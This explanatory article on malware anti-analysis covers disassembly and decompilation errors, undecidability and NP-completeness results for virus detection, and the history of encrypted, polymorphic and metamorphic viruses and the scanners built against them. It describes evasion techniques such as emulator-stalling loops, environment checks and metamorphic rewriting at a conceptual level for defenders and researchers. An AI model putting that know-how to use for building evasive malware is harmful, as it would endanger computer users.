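# Anti-Analysis in Malware: What the Contest Shows About Reading Hostile Code

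## What does it mean for hostile code to get easier or harder to read?

Malware is software that does things the computer's owner would not agree to, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom. Defenders want to know what a piece of malware does, but they almost never have its source code. They have a file, called a sample, and must work out its behaviour from the machine code inside, which is called reverse engineering. Since the late 1980s, malware authors have tried to frustrate this work with anti-analysis, meaning anything they put into a program to stop people or tools from finding out what it does. Analysts have built tools to read the programs anyway, and malware authors have changed their programs in response.

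There is no single answer to whether hostile code has become easier or harder to read since then. "Reading" covers several tasks, some much easier than others, and analysts rarely encounter the hardest program anyone could write.

### From source code to machine code and back

A harmless program is enough to show what the reader is up against. It compares today's date with a stored one and prints one of two messages. In the programming language C, its author might write:

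```c
/* Greet the user on the anniversary. */
int main(void)
{
    int today = date_today();
    int anniversary = 20270301;

    if (today == anniversary)
        puts("Today is the day.");
    else
        puts("Not today.");
    return 0;
}
```

The helper function `date_today` returns the date as one number, such as 20270301 for 1 March 2027, and `puts` prints a line of text.

A processor cannot run this text, so a compiler first translates it into machine code, a string of bytes, and drops whatever the processor doesn't need. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that this process removes comments, most names and much of the information about the type of data each variable holds, and turns loops and conditions into jumps from one address to another. *Behavioral Containment* (2026) adds that software makers commonly strip the names of internal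 functions from the finished file, and that a compiler may copy one function's body into another, so that a single function in the file mixes code from several in the source.

Here is the core of the compiled date program. Each line gives an address, the bytes stored there, and the instruction they encode.

```
401136   e8 55 00 00 00    call  0x401190
40113b   3d dd 4c 35 01    cmp   eax, 0x1354cdd
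401140   75 0c             jne   0x40114e
401142   bf 04 20 40 00    mov   edi, 0x402004
401147   e8 e4 fe ff ff    call  puts
40114c   eb 0a             jmp   0x401158
40114e   bf 16 20 40 00    mov   edi, 0x402016
401153   e8 d8 fe ff ff    call  puts
```

A disassembler produces the right-hand column from the bytes. The column still shows the comparison (`cmp`) and the branch that follows it (`jne`, "jump if not equal"), but not the name `anniversary`. The value of `anniversary` is still there, written in base 16 as 1354cdd, but nothing marks it as a date.

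Translating bytes into instructions is mechanical once it is clear where each instruction begins, but that can be hard to determine. *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable* (Engel, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026) gives a small program in which the byte 2A is data and the next byte, C3, is the instruction that ends the function. If a disassembler reads the two bytes together, it shows a valid subtraction, and the end of the function is missing from the listing. Numbers can be ambiguous too. For example, 0x1354cdd could be a date or an address. No general procedure can separate instructions from data in every program (the problem is undecidable), and Engel and colleagues point out that the best tools often fail in practice, even on benign programs straight from a compiler.

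Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, tested disassemblers on 3,788 Linux and Windows files, all free of obfuscation, which is any change that keeps a program's behaviour but makes it harder to understand. Some tools use linear sweep, which decodes the code straight through and makes mistakes where data is mixed in with the instructions. Others use recursive descent, which starts at the program's entry point and follows each jump and call. It makes fewer mistakes but can't follow jumps whose destinations the program calculates while running, and on its own it missed 49.35% of the code on average. Tool builders recover some of the missing code with rules of thumb, such as searching for the byte patterns that usually begin functions, but these introduce some errors. Someone who wants to hide code therefore has an advantage from the start, because disassemblers already make mistakes on unobfuscated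 programs.

A decompiler goes a step further and rebuilds something like C. For the date program the result would look roughly like this:

```c
undefined4 FUN_00401132(void)
{
  int iVar1;

  iVar1 = FUN_00401190();
  if (iVar1 == 0x1354cdd) {
    puts("Today is the day.");
  }
  else {
    puts("Not today.");
  }
  return 0;
}
```

Names like `iVar1` and `undefined4` are placeholders. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) points out that they at least leave the unresolved parts visible. This is easy to read for decompiled code, but the analyst still has to open `FUN_00401190` to learn that it returns the date, and then recognize that 0x1354cdd is 20270301 in decimal, which stands for 1 March 2027.

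Decompiled code can also be wrong. *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) compares 235 decompiled functions from four decompilers with their originals and sorts the defects into 52 categories. Many defects only slow the reader down, but others change the code's meaning. In one example, the original function returns nothing, but the decompiled version returns a value.

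### Reading the code and running it

All of this is static analysis, which means examining a program's code without running it. In dynamic analysis, the analyst runs the program and records what it does, usually in a sandbox, an isolated and instrumented machine that runs samples automatically.

Reading a program's code and running it can each miss what the other reveals. A static reader of the date program sees both messages and the condition that separates them. Someone who runs it on any day but 1 March 2027 sees "Not today." and gets no hint that another message exists. A packer is a tool that stores a program compressed or encrypted and restores it in memory at run time. If the author has used one, the static reader sees meaningless bytes, while someone who runs the file still sees a message. According to Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware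 Analysis*, the main weakness of static analysis is that the code under study may not be the code that runs.

Real malware has used date checks like this. The Michelangelo virus lay dormant until 6 March, the artist's birthday, and the Blaster worm held back its attack until after 15 August. Moser and colleagues examined 308 samples from an antivirus company. Of these, 134 read the clock, and 172 chose between branches based on something they read from their environment (the time, a file, a reply from the network). Many of those choices were mundane, such as quitting if another copy was already running. But for 43 samples, the researchers observed more than three times as much code when they forced the other branches to run.

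Setting the clock forward does not always trigger malware that waits for a date. *Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006) describes the Kama Sutra worm, which deleted files on the third of every month but checked the date only once, half an hour after infection or a restart. An analyst who infects a machine on 1 January and then runs the clock forward through a whole year sees no files deleted, because the worm made its only check on the 1st.

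In practice, analysts alternate between running the code and reading it. In *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007) describe an analyst who runs the sample, perhaps sees nothing, disassembles some of it, guesses which input or setting to change and runs it again. This continues until the analyst "runs out of time, patience, or gets lucky".

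### Detection, attribution and understanding

A defender may want to detect malware, attribute it or understand it. Detection means knowing that a file is malicious. Attribution here means assigning the file to a known malware family, not naming the culprit. Understanding means knowing what the file does and under what conditions. Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues (2018) observe in *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* that the line between detection and analysis has blurred, since sandboxes now serve for both. The distinction is still useful because a defender can detect malware without understanding what it does.

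Classifiers can detect malware from a file's surface features, even when its code is unreadable. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on 67,000 samples from 670 families, using features such as file headers, text strings and short runs of bytes. About 22% of the samples used an off-the-shelf packer or a similar protection. The researchers did not try to unpack them, and found no correlation between packing and accuracy.

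Malicious files can also often be attributed to a family. In *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), 1,356,182 of 1,616,000 malicious files have a family label, about 84%, but only 733,142, about 45%, have a behaviour tag. The gap is only a rough guide, because both kinds of label come from the names that antivirus products give to files, and those names may not mention behaviour. Even when a file has a tag such as "ransomware", the tag falls far short of an understanding of the file.

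In *What Malware Actually Does*, Andam, Grant and Kaabouch (2026) ran 6,835 malicious samples from known families in a sandbox to see what each would do. Only 1,793 left enough of a trace to study. These included 61 of the 65 Vidar samples and 73 of the 263 DCRat samples, but none of the 200 Phorpiex samples, which made a few brief checks of their environment and quit within seconds. Those samples had already been detected and attributed, and the sandbox run added nothing. Another sandbox, or a person with a disassembler, might have done better. Some of the three quarters that left too little to study may also have stopped early for reasons unrelated to evasion.

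How well a defender needs to understand hostile code depends on the task. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 professionals for *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*. One mainly wanted file fingerprints and network addresses to block, which takes little reading. Seven tracked attackers' techniques and procedures, which was the most demanding work. Even a perfect decompilation may not show whether a program is malicious. *TriggerScope* describes a navigation program that fetches a long route instead of the shortest one after a hard-coded date. A reader who understands every line still has to decide that no honest navigation program would do this.

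### The worst case, the typical sample and the cost per sample

For any of these jobs, "harder" can refer to three quantities. The worst case is the hardest program an author could write with the methods known at the time. The typical sample is what authors usually write. The effort per sample is the time, skill and money a defender needs for each file. These can move in different directions, as the example of a hypothetical laboratory shows.

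Say the laboratory receives 100 samples a month and wants to understand them all. In the first year, 60 are plain and take an hour each. The other 40 are packed with a common packer and take six hours each by hand. That makes 300 hours a month, or three per sample. The hardest program anyone knows how to write would take 200 hours to understand, but none of the 100 samples is that hard.

A year later, somebody has released a tool that undoes the common packer in seconds. Packing has also become more popular, so 79 of the 100 samples now use that packer and 20 are plain. Each of these 99 takes an hour. The remaining sample uses a newly published protection that nobody can undo, and the laboratory gives up on it after 20 hours. The total is 119 hours, about 1.2 per sample.

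| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 200 hours | nobody can read it |
| Typical sample | plain | packed |
| Cost per sample | 3 hours | about 1.2 hours |

The average effort needed to read a sample has fallen by more than half, even though the typical sample has more protection than before and the worst case has gone from very difficult to hopeless. But the average doesn't show that one file was abandoned. If that file came from the one break-in that mattered, the effort saved on the others does little to make up for it.

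The time each sample takes to read matters so much because there are so many samples. In 2007 Moser and colleagues wrote that antivirus companies received up to several hundred new samples a day. By 2022, according to figures that Dambra and colleagues cite from AV-TEST and Kaspersky, more than 400,000 new malicious programs appeared each day. At 1.2 hours each, reading them all would take 60,000 people working eight-hour days. Nobody does this. Most defenders only detect or attribute most samples, and some of the analysts whom Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed sort files into families to avoid studying the same malware twice.

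### Who moves first

Malware authors can test their code privately before defenders see it. Anyone can buy antivirus products, and several of the main analysis tools are free, so an author can try a draft against them, change it, and release it only when it passes. There is little direct evidence of how often authors do this, but there is some indirect evidence. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that had at first passed every scanner on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus products. When the service scanned the files again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one. Testing before release would produce this pattern, though a file can also escape detection merely because it is new. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the machine-learning detector published with the dataset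 caught 94.48% of ordinary test malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but did substantially worse on these files.

After malware is released, the advantage shifts to the analyst. The author cannot alter the copies that defenders already hold, while the analyst can rerun the same file on a freshly restored machine as often as necessary, or set it aside until better tools exist. Sober.X, for example, was a packed worm programmed to start fetching new instructions on 6 January 2006 from web addresses that looked random. Crandall and colleagues recount that antivirus analysts extracted the date and the addresses from the packed code months ahead, so the companies running the web servers could block anyone from registering those addresses.

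Although analysts can study a file indefinitely, they sometimes need an answer by a deadline. Finding the date in the Sober.X worm's code on 7 January would have been useless. The finished file also doesn't always contain the whole attack. Analysts could learn from Sober.X when and where it would look for its instructions, but the instructions themselves were not in the file.

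## Does undecidability explain why malware is hard to analyse?

Separating instructions from data is one of many tasks that malware researchers have called undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can handle every program correctly. In *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*, Bueno, Compton and colleagues (2013) collect papers that call virus detection, trigger detection and other analysis tasks undecidable. Most of these papers give no proof. Bueno and colleagues don't dispute the claims, but they suspect that repeating them has influenced what researchers try.

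The undecidability theorems are correct, but they explain little of why malware is hard to analyse. They rule out a perfect procedure for all possible programs, whereas an analyst has one file and can tolerate some mistakes.

### A program that contradicts its detector

The oldest of these results is Fred Cohen's argument that no program can detect all viruses, which already appears in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). In *Computer Viruses* (1987), he defines a virus as a program that infects others by altering them to contain a copy of itself, possibly modified.

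Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes, returns either "virus" or "clean", and is never wrong. Then someone else can write a program that runs D on itself:

```
program contrary:
    if D(contrary) returns "virus":
        stop
    otherwise:
        infect another program
```

If D returns "virus", the program stops without infecting anything, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "clean", the program infects another program, so D is wrong again. The same trick works against any candidate for D, so no perfect detector exists.

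*Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* (Selçuk, Orhan and Batur) mentions a gap that Franz Steinparz noticed in 1991. If D is a virus, then `contrary` infects something by running D, and "virus" is the right answer. The argument therefore rules out only detectors that are not viruses. Cohen later gave a more formal proof based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

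The impossibility proof relies on `contrary`, but the program is easy to read. An analyst who runs D on it knows exactly what it will do, and a different detector could classify it correctly. Its author would then have to write a new program to defeat that detector.

Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, describe a single virus that no program can detect without error. The virus is polymorphic, so its code differs from copy to copy. Each copy contains a subroutine, runs it on the copy's own code, and spreads only if the subroutine returns "false". When the virus spreads, it replaces the subroutine in the new copy with a random program. Any detector is a program, so one possible copy contains that detector as its subroutine and does the opposite of what the detector predicts, just as `contrary` does. An analyst could understand this virus completely and still be unable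 to write a detector for it that never makes a mistake.

Chess and White expected their result to have little practical effect. They can force a scanner to make a mistake only about a file that differs from a working virus in one subroutine, and no user would complain if the scanner flagged that file.

### Viruses of limited length

These proofs assume a machine with unlimited memory and time. *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete* (Spinellis, 2003) covers a more realistic case, in which the scanner looks for one known virus of limited length.

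A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a quick method for solving any one of them would yield a quick method for all. Nobody knows of such a method. The P versus NP question is whether one exists, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved in late November 2026.

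Satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem, is the problem of deciding whether the true-or-false variables in a formula can be set to make the formula true. Spinellis designed a virus that tests a new setting each time it copies itself. Each copy carries a formula, a counter and a flag. To make the next copy, the virus reads a setting from the binary digits of the counter, turns the flag on if that setting makes the formula true, and adds one to the counter.

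With the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", both variables are false at 0, so the formula is false. At 1, only x₀ is true, and the formula is still false. At 2, only x₁ is true, which makes the formula true and turns the flag on. At 3, both variables are true and the formula is false again, but the flag stays on. Trying every setting takes four generations for two variables and 2ᴺ for N variables.

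A scanner must then decide whether a file with the flag on and the counter at its final value descends from the original virus. It does only if some setting of the formula's variables makes the formula true. A scanner that always answered correctly and quickly would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

But Spinellis also describes an easy workaround. A scanner could report every file that contains the virus's copying routine, whatever the values of the flag and counter. It would wrongly report a few files that the virus could never have produced, but users would probably tolerate that, and its running time would grow only in proportion to the file's length.

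*Code obfuscation techniques for metamorphic viruses* (Borello and Mé, 2008) extended the result to one kind of metamorphic virus, meaning a virus that rewrites its whole body in each copy. This kind cuts its code into blocks, shuffles them, and ends each block with a branch to two possible successors, arranged so that the blocks still run in their original order. Recognizing such a variant is NP-complete if the scanner assumes that every path through the code can run. Borello and Mé acknowledged that real scanners may raise false alarms, but they thought viruses built this way could defeat the detectors of the time. Venkatachalam and Stamp tested this in *Detecting Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses* by building a virus generator that follows Borello and Mé's result. Statistical models detected the viruses it produced, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns scanners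 that never make a mistake.

### Unpacking on an ideal machine and on a real one

In 2006 Royal and colleagues presented PolyUnpack, a tool for extracting the hidden code of packed programs, and proved in an appendix that no procedure can tell for every program whether it unpacks code. Many later papers cite the proof. Bueno and colleagues prove the result again using a model that is more like a computer, and then add limits to the model.

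Their model is a random access stored program machine. It has one register for arithmetic, a pointer to the next instruction, and numbered memory cells that hold both instructions and data. Every instruction is a single integer, equal to 16 times its operand plus a code for the operation. The integer 39, for example, is 2 × 16 + 7, and since 7 is a code for addition, it means "add the contents of cell 2 to the register". The same 39 could also be data. Unlike a real computer, the machine has infinitely many cells, and each can hold an integer of any size.

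A program for this machine specifies which cells hold instructions at the start and which hold data. Bueno and colleagues define the program as unpacking if it ever executes something outside its original instruction cells or writes to one of them. An observer can check this after every step. The definition doesn't depend on malice, so a web browser that compiles scripts while it runs would also meet it.

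Without limits, detecting unpacking is undecidable. The proof starts from an interpreter, a program that reads another program as data and carries out its instructions. The interpreter executes only its own instructions and never changes them, so it does not unpack, whatever program it is given. Bueno and colleagues alter it to jump into a data cell when the interpreted program would halt. The altered interpreter unpacks if and only if the other program halts. A perfect unpacking detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

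The problem becomes decidable if the machine's memory is limited. The machine then has only finitely many configurations, each made up of the contents of its memory, register and pointer and the input it has yet to read. If it runs for more steps than there are configurations, it must have repeated one, so it is in a loop and will never do anything it hasn't already done. A detector can therefore run the program on every input up to a chosen size, watch for unpacking, and stop each run once it exceeds that number of steps.

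Detecting unpacking is decidable on real computers because their memory is limited, but this does not help the analyst. A single kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits, and Bueno and colleagues note that their procedure would run for many times the life of the universe on a real computer.

A limit on time is more useful. The problem of deciding, given a program and a number of steps t, whether some input makes the program unpack within t steps is NP-complete. It is in NP because anyone who has the right input can run the program for t steps and watch it unpack. To show that it is as hard as satisfiability, Bueno and colleagues describe a program that contains a formula, reads a setting of the variables as input, and unpacks only if that setting makes the formula true. Predicting whether this program can ever unpack means working out whether the formula can be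 true.

The only difficulty here is finding the input. If a packed sample restores its code on every run, the analyst can simply run it. If a sample waits for an unknown 32-bit number, an analyst who can try a million numbers a second will need at most 72 minutes. At that rate, a 64-bit number could take about 585,000 years. The analyst may not have to guess, though, because the answer is sometimes in the code. If a program compares today's date with 1 March 2027, a reader or a tool can find that date there. NP-completeness means that some conditions are probably very hard to resolve, but not that all of them are. Malware authors can add hard conditions, but they have to construct them deliberately.

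### What chip designers did about hard problems

Bueno and colleagues use the history of hardware verification to argue that an "undecidable" or "NP-complete" problem need not be hopeless for someone with a sample to analyse. In hardware verification, engineers try to prove that a chip design can never enter a faulty state. Bueno and colleagues describe this problem, too, as NP-complete. A design with n flip-flops, which are one-bit memory elements, has 2ⁿ states, so each added flip-flop doubles the number. Yet over three decades engineers learned to check much larger designs.

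| Approach | Approximate size of design |
|---|---|
| Examine each state separately (early 1980s) | 16 flip-flops |
| Treat sets of related states as a unit | 66 |
| Search only for faults a few steps away | several hundred |
| Leave out some details of the design | 500 |
| Summarize facts about the states during the search | 5,000 |

The engineers found better ways to search and sometimes accepted a weaker answer, so they didn't need a quick method for every NP-complete problem. A search limited to faults within about ten steps, for example, gives a weaker answer because it can miss a fault that takes longer to appear.

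Bueno and colleagues conclude from this history that malware researchers should look for approximations, rules of thumb, special-purpose hardware and methods that are fast on most inputs. They also suggest that an exact tool would be worth having even if it were far too slow for daily use, because researchers could test faster tools against its answers. Their most ambitious hope is for an antivirus product that takes a minute or two to guarantee that a program will not unpack in the next six months, though they admit this seems far from reality.

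The comparison with chips is encouraging but limited. Five thousand flip-flops hold 625 bytes, far less than the memory of an ordinary program. Chip designers also want their designs to pass and can avoid structures that the checker handles badly, while a malware author can seek them out. Even a perfect unpacking detector would miss some hidden code. Bueno and colleagues exclude programs protected by a private virtual machine, in which an interpreter runs code written in a made-up instruction set. Such an interpreter never has to execute its data directly, so it doesn't have to unpack anything.

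### From every program to one file

The lack of a general procedure does not make any particular sample unreadable, because undecidability applies only to infinite collections of programs. Whether one sample will ever unpack on a given input has a yes or no answer, so one of two trivial programs, one that always prints "yes" and one that always prints "no", gets it right. A long enough table of answers would cover the 400,000 or so new malicious programs that appear in a day. Somebody still has to fill in the table, which may be very hard, but not because of undecidability. Chess and White's virus is no exception, since it is an endless family of files.

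An analyst also doesn't always need the yes-or-no answer to understand a program. For example, a sample might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and unpack only if it finds one. Perhaps nobody can say whether it will ever unpack, but the analyst can still read the condition, explain it, and extract the packed code without waiting for the search to finish.

Cohen made a similar concession in 1984. His simplest example virus marks infected files with the line 1234567, and a scanner can find the virus by looking for that line. The virus's author can change the line to 123456, and the scanner has to change too. This back-and-forth would continue even if every question about programs were decidable.

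Tools also solve individual cases of undecidable problems. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool by Christodorescu and colleagues that looks for general patterns of malicious behaviour, such as a loop that decrypts code. The general matching problem is undecidable, but the tool recognized all 14 variants of the Netsky and Bagle email worms in its test. It missed all seven variants of the Sober worm because the prototype could not handle calls to a Visual Basic library, which more programming could fix. Brumley and colleagues built MineSweeper to find hidden triggers, and it found the trigger in every piece of malware they tested, in 2 to 28 minutes. Both tests were too small to show how often such tools succeed, and neither shows that the tools would work on code written to defeat them.

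Those success rates do not follow from undecidability either. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which proves a related theorem about filtering the output of language models, notes that such a result sets no minimum for the average error and does not determine how likely or how damaging a successful attack is. The same holds for malware, where only measurements on real samples can show how often analysis fails and how much damage results.

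### Errors an analyst can accept

*Software is infrastructure* (2025) states that the theorems rule out, in general, a tool that decides every property of every program's behaviour fully automatically and in finite time. Relaxing any of these requirements can make a useful tool possible, and practical malware analysis relaxes several.

Scanner developers accept both false alarms and misses. Chess and White observe that every widely used scanner would flag an enormous number of harmless files that nobody has ever created. Users, however, care about false alarms on the files they actually have. Cohen himself suggested tolerating both kinds of error to catch many viruses.

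A tool may also leave some cases undecided. Christodorescu and colleagues' tool returns either "yes" or "don't know". Similarly, if a sample unpacks in a sandbox, the analyst knows that it can, but if nothing happens in five minutes, the analyst still doesn't know whether it can. It is dangerous to treat that result as "clean". Finally, an analyst can give up full automation and step in where the tool gets stuck, but this takes more of the analyst's time.

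How much error is acceptable depends on the job. A scanner on millions of computers can't keep deleting legitimate software, but an analyst with one sample can check a guess and discard it if it's wrong. Someone looking for a hidden trigger may accept many false leads to avoid missing the real one.

Spinellis asked whether viruses could come to vary so much that any pattern loose enough to catch them would also match many legitimate files. He saw this as a practical danger for scanners, and it has little to do with perfect detection.

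## How did virus scanners catch viruses that rewrite themselves?

The first file viruses made identical copies of themselves. A researcher chose a run of bytes, called a signature, that appeared in every copy and in no known legitimate program, and scanners searched for it. Searching whole files for hundreds of signatures was slow on early PCs. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how developers made it faster. Almost all viruses were shorter than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of a file, so a scanner could check less than 8 kilobytes and skip the rest.

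Virus authors responded by making each copy look different, and scanner developers had to find something the copies still shared. They usually succeeded, but each new kind of virus left them less to match and made matching slower.

### Encrypted viruses

Cascade, a virus from the late 1980s, stored its body encrypted. A processor can't run encrypted instructions, so an encrypted virus begins with a short, unencrypted decryption routine, which restores the body in memory and then jumps to it. Most of these viruses changed the key with each infection, which made the body look different in every file. The decryption routine stayed the same, so scanners used it as the signature.

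These signatures were often only 10 to 15 bytes long, which made it more likely that a scanner would flag a clean file or name the wrong virus. Developers therefore added a second check, x-raying, which attacks a virus's encryption without knowing the key in advance or running the virus. Nachenberg illustrates virus encryption by shifting each letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places, the key. With a key of 2, VIRUS becomes XKTWU. If a scanner looking for VIRUS finds XKTWU, it can guess that X stands for V, which would make the key 2. Shifting the other letters back by 2 gives IRUS, which confirms the guess. If a letter didn't fit, the scanner would move on.

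X-raying fails against strong encryption. *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (Fiñones and Fernandez, 2006) reports that it works only on viruses whose ciphers have weaknesses or come from a small set. But many viruses used such ciphers, and Nachenberg wrote in 1997 that scanners caught encrypted viruses quickly and easily.

### Polymorphic viruses

The 1260 virus changed its decryption routine as well. Fridrik Skulason, who analyzed it for Virus Bulletin (1990), found only eight working instructions in the routine. The virus mixed these with randomly chosen instructions that had no effect on the decryption, and it reordered the working ones where the order didn't matter. The longest sequence of bytes shared by all copies was three bytes. That would make a poor signature, because any given three-byte sequence turns up by chance about once in every 17 megabytes of random data.

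Skulason pointed out two features that a scanner could still use. Every infected file began with a jump to a point exactly 1,260 bytes before its end, and the eight working instructions all appeared, in some order, within 39 bytes of that point. A scanner can check for these features with a small program instead of a byte pattern. This is called algorithmic detection. It works, but somebody has to understand each virus in detail and write code for it. According to Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, this often took days or months for a single virus.

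In early 1992, a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, or MtE, which let people who lacked the skill to design a polymorphic virus assemble one. Computer Knowledge's *1992 Michelangelo* describes a package containing the compiled engine, the source code of a simple virus, and instructions for linking the two.

The better antivirus laboratories quickly shipped detectors that found 90% to 99% of MtE infections, and later ones that found them all. Ször and Ferrie explain in *Hunting For Metamorphic* why even a 10% miss rate was serious. When a user restores the detected files from backup, the copies the scanner missed can infect them again, and some of the new copies will escape detection too. If every restored file is reinfected and a tenth of the new copies escape each time, the scanner will miss the virus in about 65% of the files after ten rounds and 90% after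 22.

But defenders could also take advantage of the shared engine. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* reported in May 1992 that the researcher Joe Wells could detect MtE viruses by looking for signs of the engine instead of the individual virus. One detector could cover many viruses, although it couldn't always tell them apart.

Polymorphic viruses made the hardest detection cases harder, but most viruses weren't polymorphic. In 1996, Symantec put polymorphic viruses at about 5% of more than 8,000 known viruses, and only 20 of them were spreading among users. The rest still took up antivirus companies' time because customers and product testers expected scanners to detect them.

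### Letting the virus decrypt itself

A polymorphic virus changes the appearance of its decryption routine, but the routine always restores the same body. Antivirus companies took advantage of this in the mid-1990s by building emulators into their scanners. An emulator imitates a processor or a whole computer in software, so it can run a suspicious file without giving the file access to the real machine.

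In the procedure Nachenberg describes, the scanner loads the file into the emulator, runs it from its first instruction, and tracks which parts of the emulated memory the program changes. It periodically searches those parts for signatures of known virus bodies. Because the virus decrypts itself, the complexity of its encryption hardly matters, and the scanner can identify the virus from its decrypted body. Nachenberg, who developed such a scanner at Symantec, estimated that a researcher could add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours, while its author might have spent weeks or months on the engine.

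The difficulty is deciding when to stop running a file. Most files are clean and won't reveal a virus however long they run. Nachenberg thought that running each file for five minutes would expose almost every polymorphic virus, but a disk with 2,000 programs would then take a week to scan. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but it would miss viruses that start with a few instructions that do nothing. He compared this choice to the halting problem, but in practice the limit was how long users would wait.

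Some scanners used rules to decide how long to keep emulating a file. In Symantec's example, every file starts with an estimated 10% chance of infection, and the emulator runs as long as the estimate stays above zero. Discarding a value without using it, as junk code often does, adds 1.2 percentage points. A request to the operating system, which is more typical of a legitimate program, subtracts 15. Such rules were fragile, because adjusting a scanner to catch five new viruses might make it miss ten of the 500 it already caught. Symantec's replacement, Striker, kept a separate profile for each polymorphic virus or engine and stopped when the program's behaviour no longer fitted any of them.

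Virus writers also exploited the time limit. Bistro, which appeared in October 2000, sometimes began with a loop of useless code that could repeat millions of times. A real processor runs the loop quickly, but an emulator does extra work for every instruction and may stop before it reaches the virus. Developers could program emulators to recognize and skip such loops, although Fiñones and Fernandez warn that this can cause false alarms.

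Other viruses stayed hidden however long the emulator ran them. Some spread only on certain days, the Magistr virus needed an internet connection, and some programs check whether they are running in an emulator. Defenders still had to write special detectors for these cases. But emulation made ordinary polymorphic viruses much easier to handle, and a few years later Ször and Ferrie wrote that most polymorphic viruses were "considered boring".

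### Viruses with no constant body

Every copy of a metamorphic virus has a different body, so running the virus never exposes a constant body to match. The early ones for Windows did not rewrite much. Regswap, from December 1998, only changed which registers (the processor's small storage slots) its instructions used, so a signature with wildcards for the registers still matched. Ghost, from May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines, which can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, but an ordinary signature taken from inside one subroutine matched every arrangement.

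Zperm, from the same year, was harder to detect. It broke up its code with jumps, added and removed junk, and sometimes replaced instructions with equivalents. Ször and Ferrie found that no search string could match it, in the file or in memory. But its core instructions still ran in the same order, so a scanner could follow the jumps, ignore the junk and check the sequence.

Zmist, which Virus Bulletin (2001) called extremely complex, also changed the program it infected. It took the program apart, moved blocks of code aside, inserted its own code between them, and corrected the addresses so everything still ran. Simile followed in March 2002 (Perriot, Ferrie and Ször, *Striking Similarities*, 2002). It replaced its instructions with longer or shorter equivalents, and by June it could infect both Windows and Linux programs (Virus Bulletin, *As complex as Euler's formula*, 2002).

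When a virus changes both its bytes and its instructions, a scanner can look at what the code does. ACG, a metamorphic virus for DOS, had to call the operating system. In one class of its variants, two registers held the same values at a particular call, so a scanner could run the virus in an emulator, stop at the calls and compare the values. Evol, a Windows virus, disguised its constant data as changing code, but it had to assemble the real data in memory before passing it to Windows, and an emulator could read it there. Ször and Ferrie reported that most products still missed ACG from time to time.

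Another approach is to reverse the rewriting, so that different copies become the same again. Perriot, in *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization*, proposed doing this with techniques from compilers, which routinely simplify code to make it faster. Fiñones and Fernandez describe how it would work on Simile. The scanner follows the jumps to put the instructions back in order, deletes those that do nothing, and replaces each remaining group with its simplest equivalent. Here are two versions of one small step:

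```
Copy A            Copy B            Both become
xor eax, eax      push 0            mov eax, 0
                  pop  eax
                  add  ebx, 0
```

Copy A sets the register `eax` to zero by combining it with itself. Copy B puts a zero in memory, loads it into `eax`, and adds zero to another register, which leaves that register unchanged. The two copies share no instructions, but both simplify to the same code, called the normal form, so one signature for that form matches both.

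Fiñones and Fernandez considered this the perfect solution for Simile, but very hard to implement and potentially slow. They suggested simplifying only the part of the virus that the signature covers, and running faster checks first to rule out most files. One such check for Zmist looks for a data section that takes up at least 32 kilobytes more in memory than on disk. Compressed programs can also have such a section, so this check can't identify the virus by itself.

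Defenders could catch metamorphic viruses, but they no longer had a general method that took as little computing time as emulation had for polymorphic ones. Ször and Ferrie warned that detecting a single virus that existed only in researchers' collections could slow scanning by 5–15%. If each such virus added 10%, ten of them would roughly double scan time.

### Why metamorphic engines stayed rare

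Ször and Ferrie expected more metamorphic engines within a couple of years, but the technique remained rare, partly because it restricts the virus's author. Lakhotia, Kapoor and Kumar point out in *Are Metamorphic Viruses Really Invincible?* (2004) that a metamorphic virus has to analyse its code before it can rewrite it, and the next copy has to analyse the result. The author therefore can't use any trick that would confuse the virus's own engine. Simile contained a simplifier because its code would otherwise have grown with every generation.

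In the second part of the article, Lakhotia, Kapoor and Uday (2005) examine the engine in Evol. The engine read instructions in order from beginning to end, could not handle jumps to calculated addresses, and stopped rewriting if it met an instruction it didn't know. The virus's own code therefore had to avoid anything the engine couldn't process, which made it easy to disassemble. Lakhotia and colleagues suggest a tool that applies Evol's rewriting rules backwards. Each backward step shortens the code, so the tool must eventually finish, but they leave open whether every copy would end up as the same program. A researcher would also need a sample of the virus to extract the rules, just as they would to write a signature.

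Metamorphic engines were also difficult to build and did not always help a virus spread. Zmist needed a 32-megabyte workspace, skipped computers with less than 16 megabytes of memory, and infected only programs smaller than 448 kilobytes. It inserted itself at a random place in each program, so an infected program sometimes ran without ever executing the virus.

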